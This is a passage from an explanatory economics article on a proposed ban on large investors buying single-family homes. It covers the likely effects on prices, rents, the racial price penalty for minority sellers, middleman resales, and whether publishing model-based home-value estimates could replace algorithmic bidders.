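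The condition on renting limits how iBuyers could grow. In the search model of Buchak and colleagues, iBuyers' market share nearly tripled when they could rent out houses while waiting for a buyer. Large iBuyers won't be able to do that under this exception.

### Would prices fall?

National prices should hardly change. The Daily Economy's *Are Institutions Buying Up Single-Family Homes?* uses Coven's work to calculate that eliminating all ownership by large investors would lower house prices by less than 1.7%. The Act should have a smaller effect, since it doesn't make anyone sell.

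Prices could fall more in places like Jacksonville, but probably by less than they rose when the investors arrived. In the example of the town with 100 houses for sale, algorithmic firms raised prices by $6,000 by buying two of them. If the firms stop buying, prices fall back by $6,000 if two households take their place, but stay where they are if small investors do. Coven simulated removing large investors from the market in 2019 and found that small landlords would get a large share of the houses. In the simulation, house prices fell but rents rose.

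The Act lets houses that large landlords already own stay in the rental market, so the ban won't return them to households. The ban should mainly affect who buys the houses that come up for sale from now on. Coven's figures suggest that blocking 100 purchases would leave only about 23 more homes for owner-occupiers in the long run, because builders would put up fewer houses and small landlords would keep more of theirs. The exception for new rental houses should protect some of that construction.

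### Would the race penalty return?

Raymond's results suggest that the price penalty for minority sellers could grow again if algorithmic investors stopped bidding, because rival bids seem to have reduced it more than comparable sales did. After digitization, the penalty was 2.4 log points in counties where these investors were active and 5.2 where they were absent. If their bids account for the whole difference, a minority owner selling an average-priced house would receive about $5,800 less without them.

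That is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The higher prices of recent years are now in the public records, and appraisers and models will keep using them for a while. Buyers may also have learned that these houses are worth more than they thought. In baseball, pay for on-base skill jumped just after a bestselling book explained its value, which suggests that people can correct a mistake once they know about it. But an owner-occupier who buys one house in ten years gets much less practice than a baseball team, and there is little evidence from homes with paper records that households learned from sales next door.

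Smaller algorithmic firms might also replace the large ones. In the three-house example, prices changed when a second algorithmic firm arrived, regardless of how many houses either firm owned. Now that predictive tools are cheap, two local companies with 50 houses each could maintain the competition. But they would need enough money to bid on many houses, and local investors can't borrow as cheaply as Invitation Homes or Amherst.

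The exceptions also treat sellers differently. From January 2027, large landlords can no longer buy from a household selling its own home unless the purchase qualifies for an exception, but they can keep buying from small investors for two more years. Large investors buy heavily from both groups. GAO's figures for Phoenix imply that half of the homes large investors added between 2018 and 2024 came from owner-occupiers and about 40% from other owners, including smaller investors.

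A small investor could take advantage of this by acting as a middleman. Suppose a large landlord would pay $200,000 for a minority owner's house, but households would pay only $190,000. The investor buys it for $191,000 and sells it to the landlord for $200,000. Before the ban, the landlords' bids would have given the owner much of that $9,000. If several middlemen compete, they will bid up the price and the owner will lose less. The Treasury might decide that such a quick resale doesn't qualify.

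### Where would human investors go?

Theory predicted that the entry of algorithmic firms would push human investors towards houses that are hard to value from records. The ban could push them the other way, towards standard houses in good condition, because large landlords will have to give up many of these and local investors can buy them with less competition.

But the exception for renovations gives large landlords a reason to look for houses with bad foundations or dangerous wiring, which local investors are good at judging. The landlords' models are least reliable for these houses because records rarely describe such defects, so the landlords will face more adverse selection than before. They may compensate by sending inspectors before making an offer, or by hiring the contractors they used to bid against. Human investors could therefore face less competition for standard houses and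 more for dilapidated ones.

Researchers could test these predictions by comparing places where large investors had bought heavily with similar places where they hadn't. Coven cites a study by Francke, Hans and colleagues that examined how a Dutch ban on investor purchases affected prices, rents and the make-up of neighbourhoods. A study of the American ban should also measure the race penalty. It should separate purchases by small landlords from purchases by households, so that researchers don't mistake a change of landlord for a rise in home ownership.

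### Giving everyone the estimate

To correct human errors without letting large landlords buy the houses, a government could try giving everyone a model's estimates. Zillow already publishes such estimates for free, and Fu and colleagues' results suggest that buyers and sellers pay attention to them.

A public estimate could work better than an algorithmic bidder, because people can combine it with what they see. In the three-house example, the model values each house at $200,000. People undervalue house A by $20,000 because of its wallpaper, but they correctly value B, which has a quiet garden, at $230,000 and C, which is damp, at $170,000. A buyer who realises that wallpaper is cheap to replace but damp isn't cheap to fix could use the estimate to correct the mistake about A and ignore the estimate for B and C. All three prices would then be right, which two competing algorithmic firms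 could not achieve.

People who trust the model's estimate too much could make prices less accurate. If every buyer bids halfway between their own valuation and the model's, A sells for $190,000, B for $215,000 and C for $185,000. The average error doubles, from about $6,700 to $13,300, because buyers give only half weight to what they know about the garden and the damp.

The estimate may also contain the mistake it is supposed to correct. If a Black owner sold a house at a discount five years ago, a model that uses the last sale price could undervalue the house for the next owner too.

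Raymond's study provides some indirect evidence on whether public information is enough to reduce the race penalty. Digitization made past sales records easier for households to find and gave websites better data for their estimates. Yet in counties without active algorithmic investors, the penalty fell only from 5.8 to 5.2 log points. These were mostly small markets, and few households may have looked at the records or seen a good estimate based on them. Still, the penalty fell much further where households faced rivals willing to pay more.
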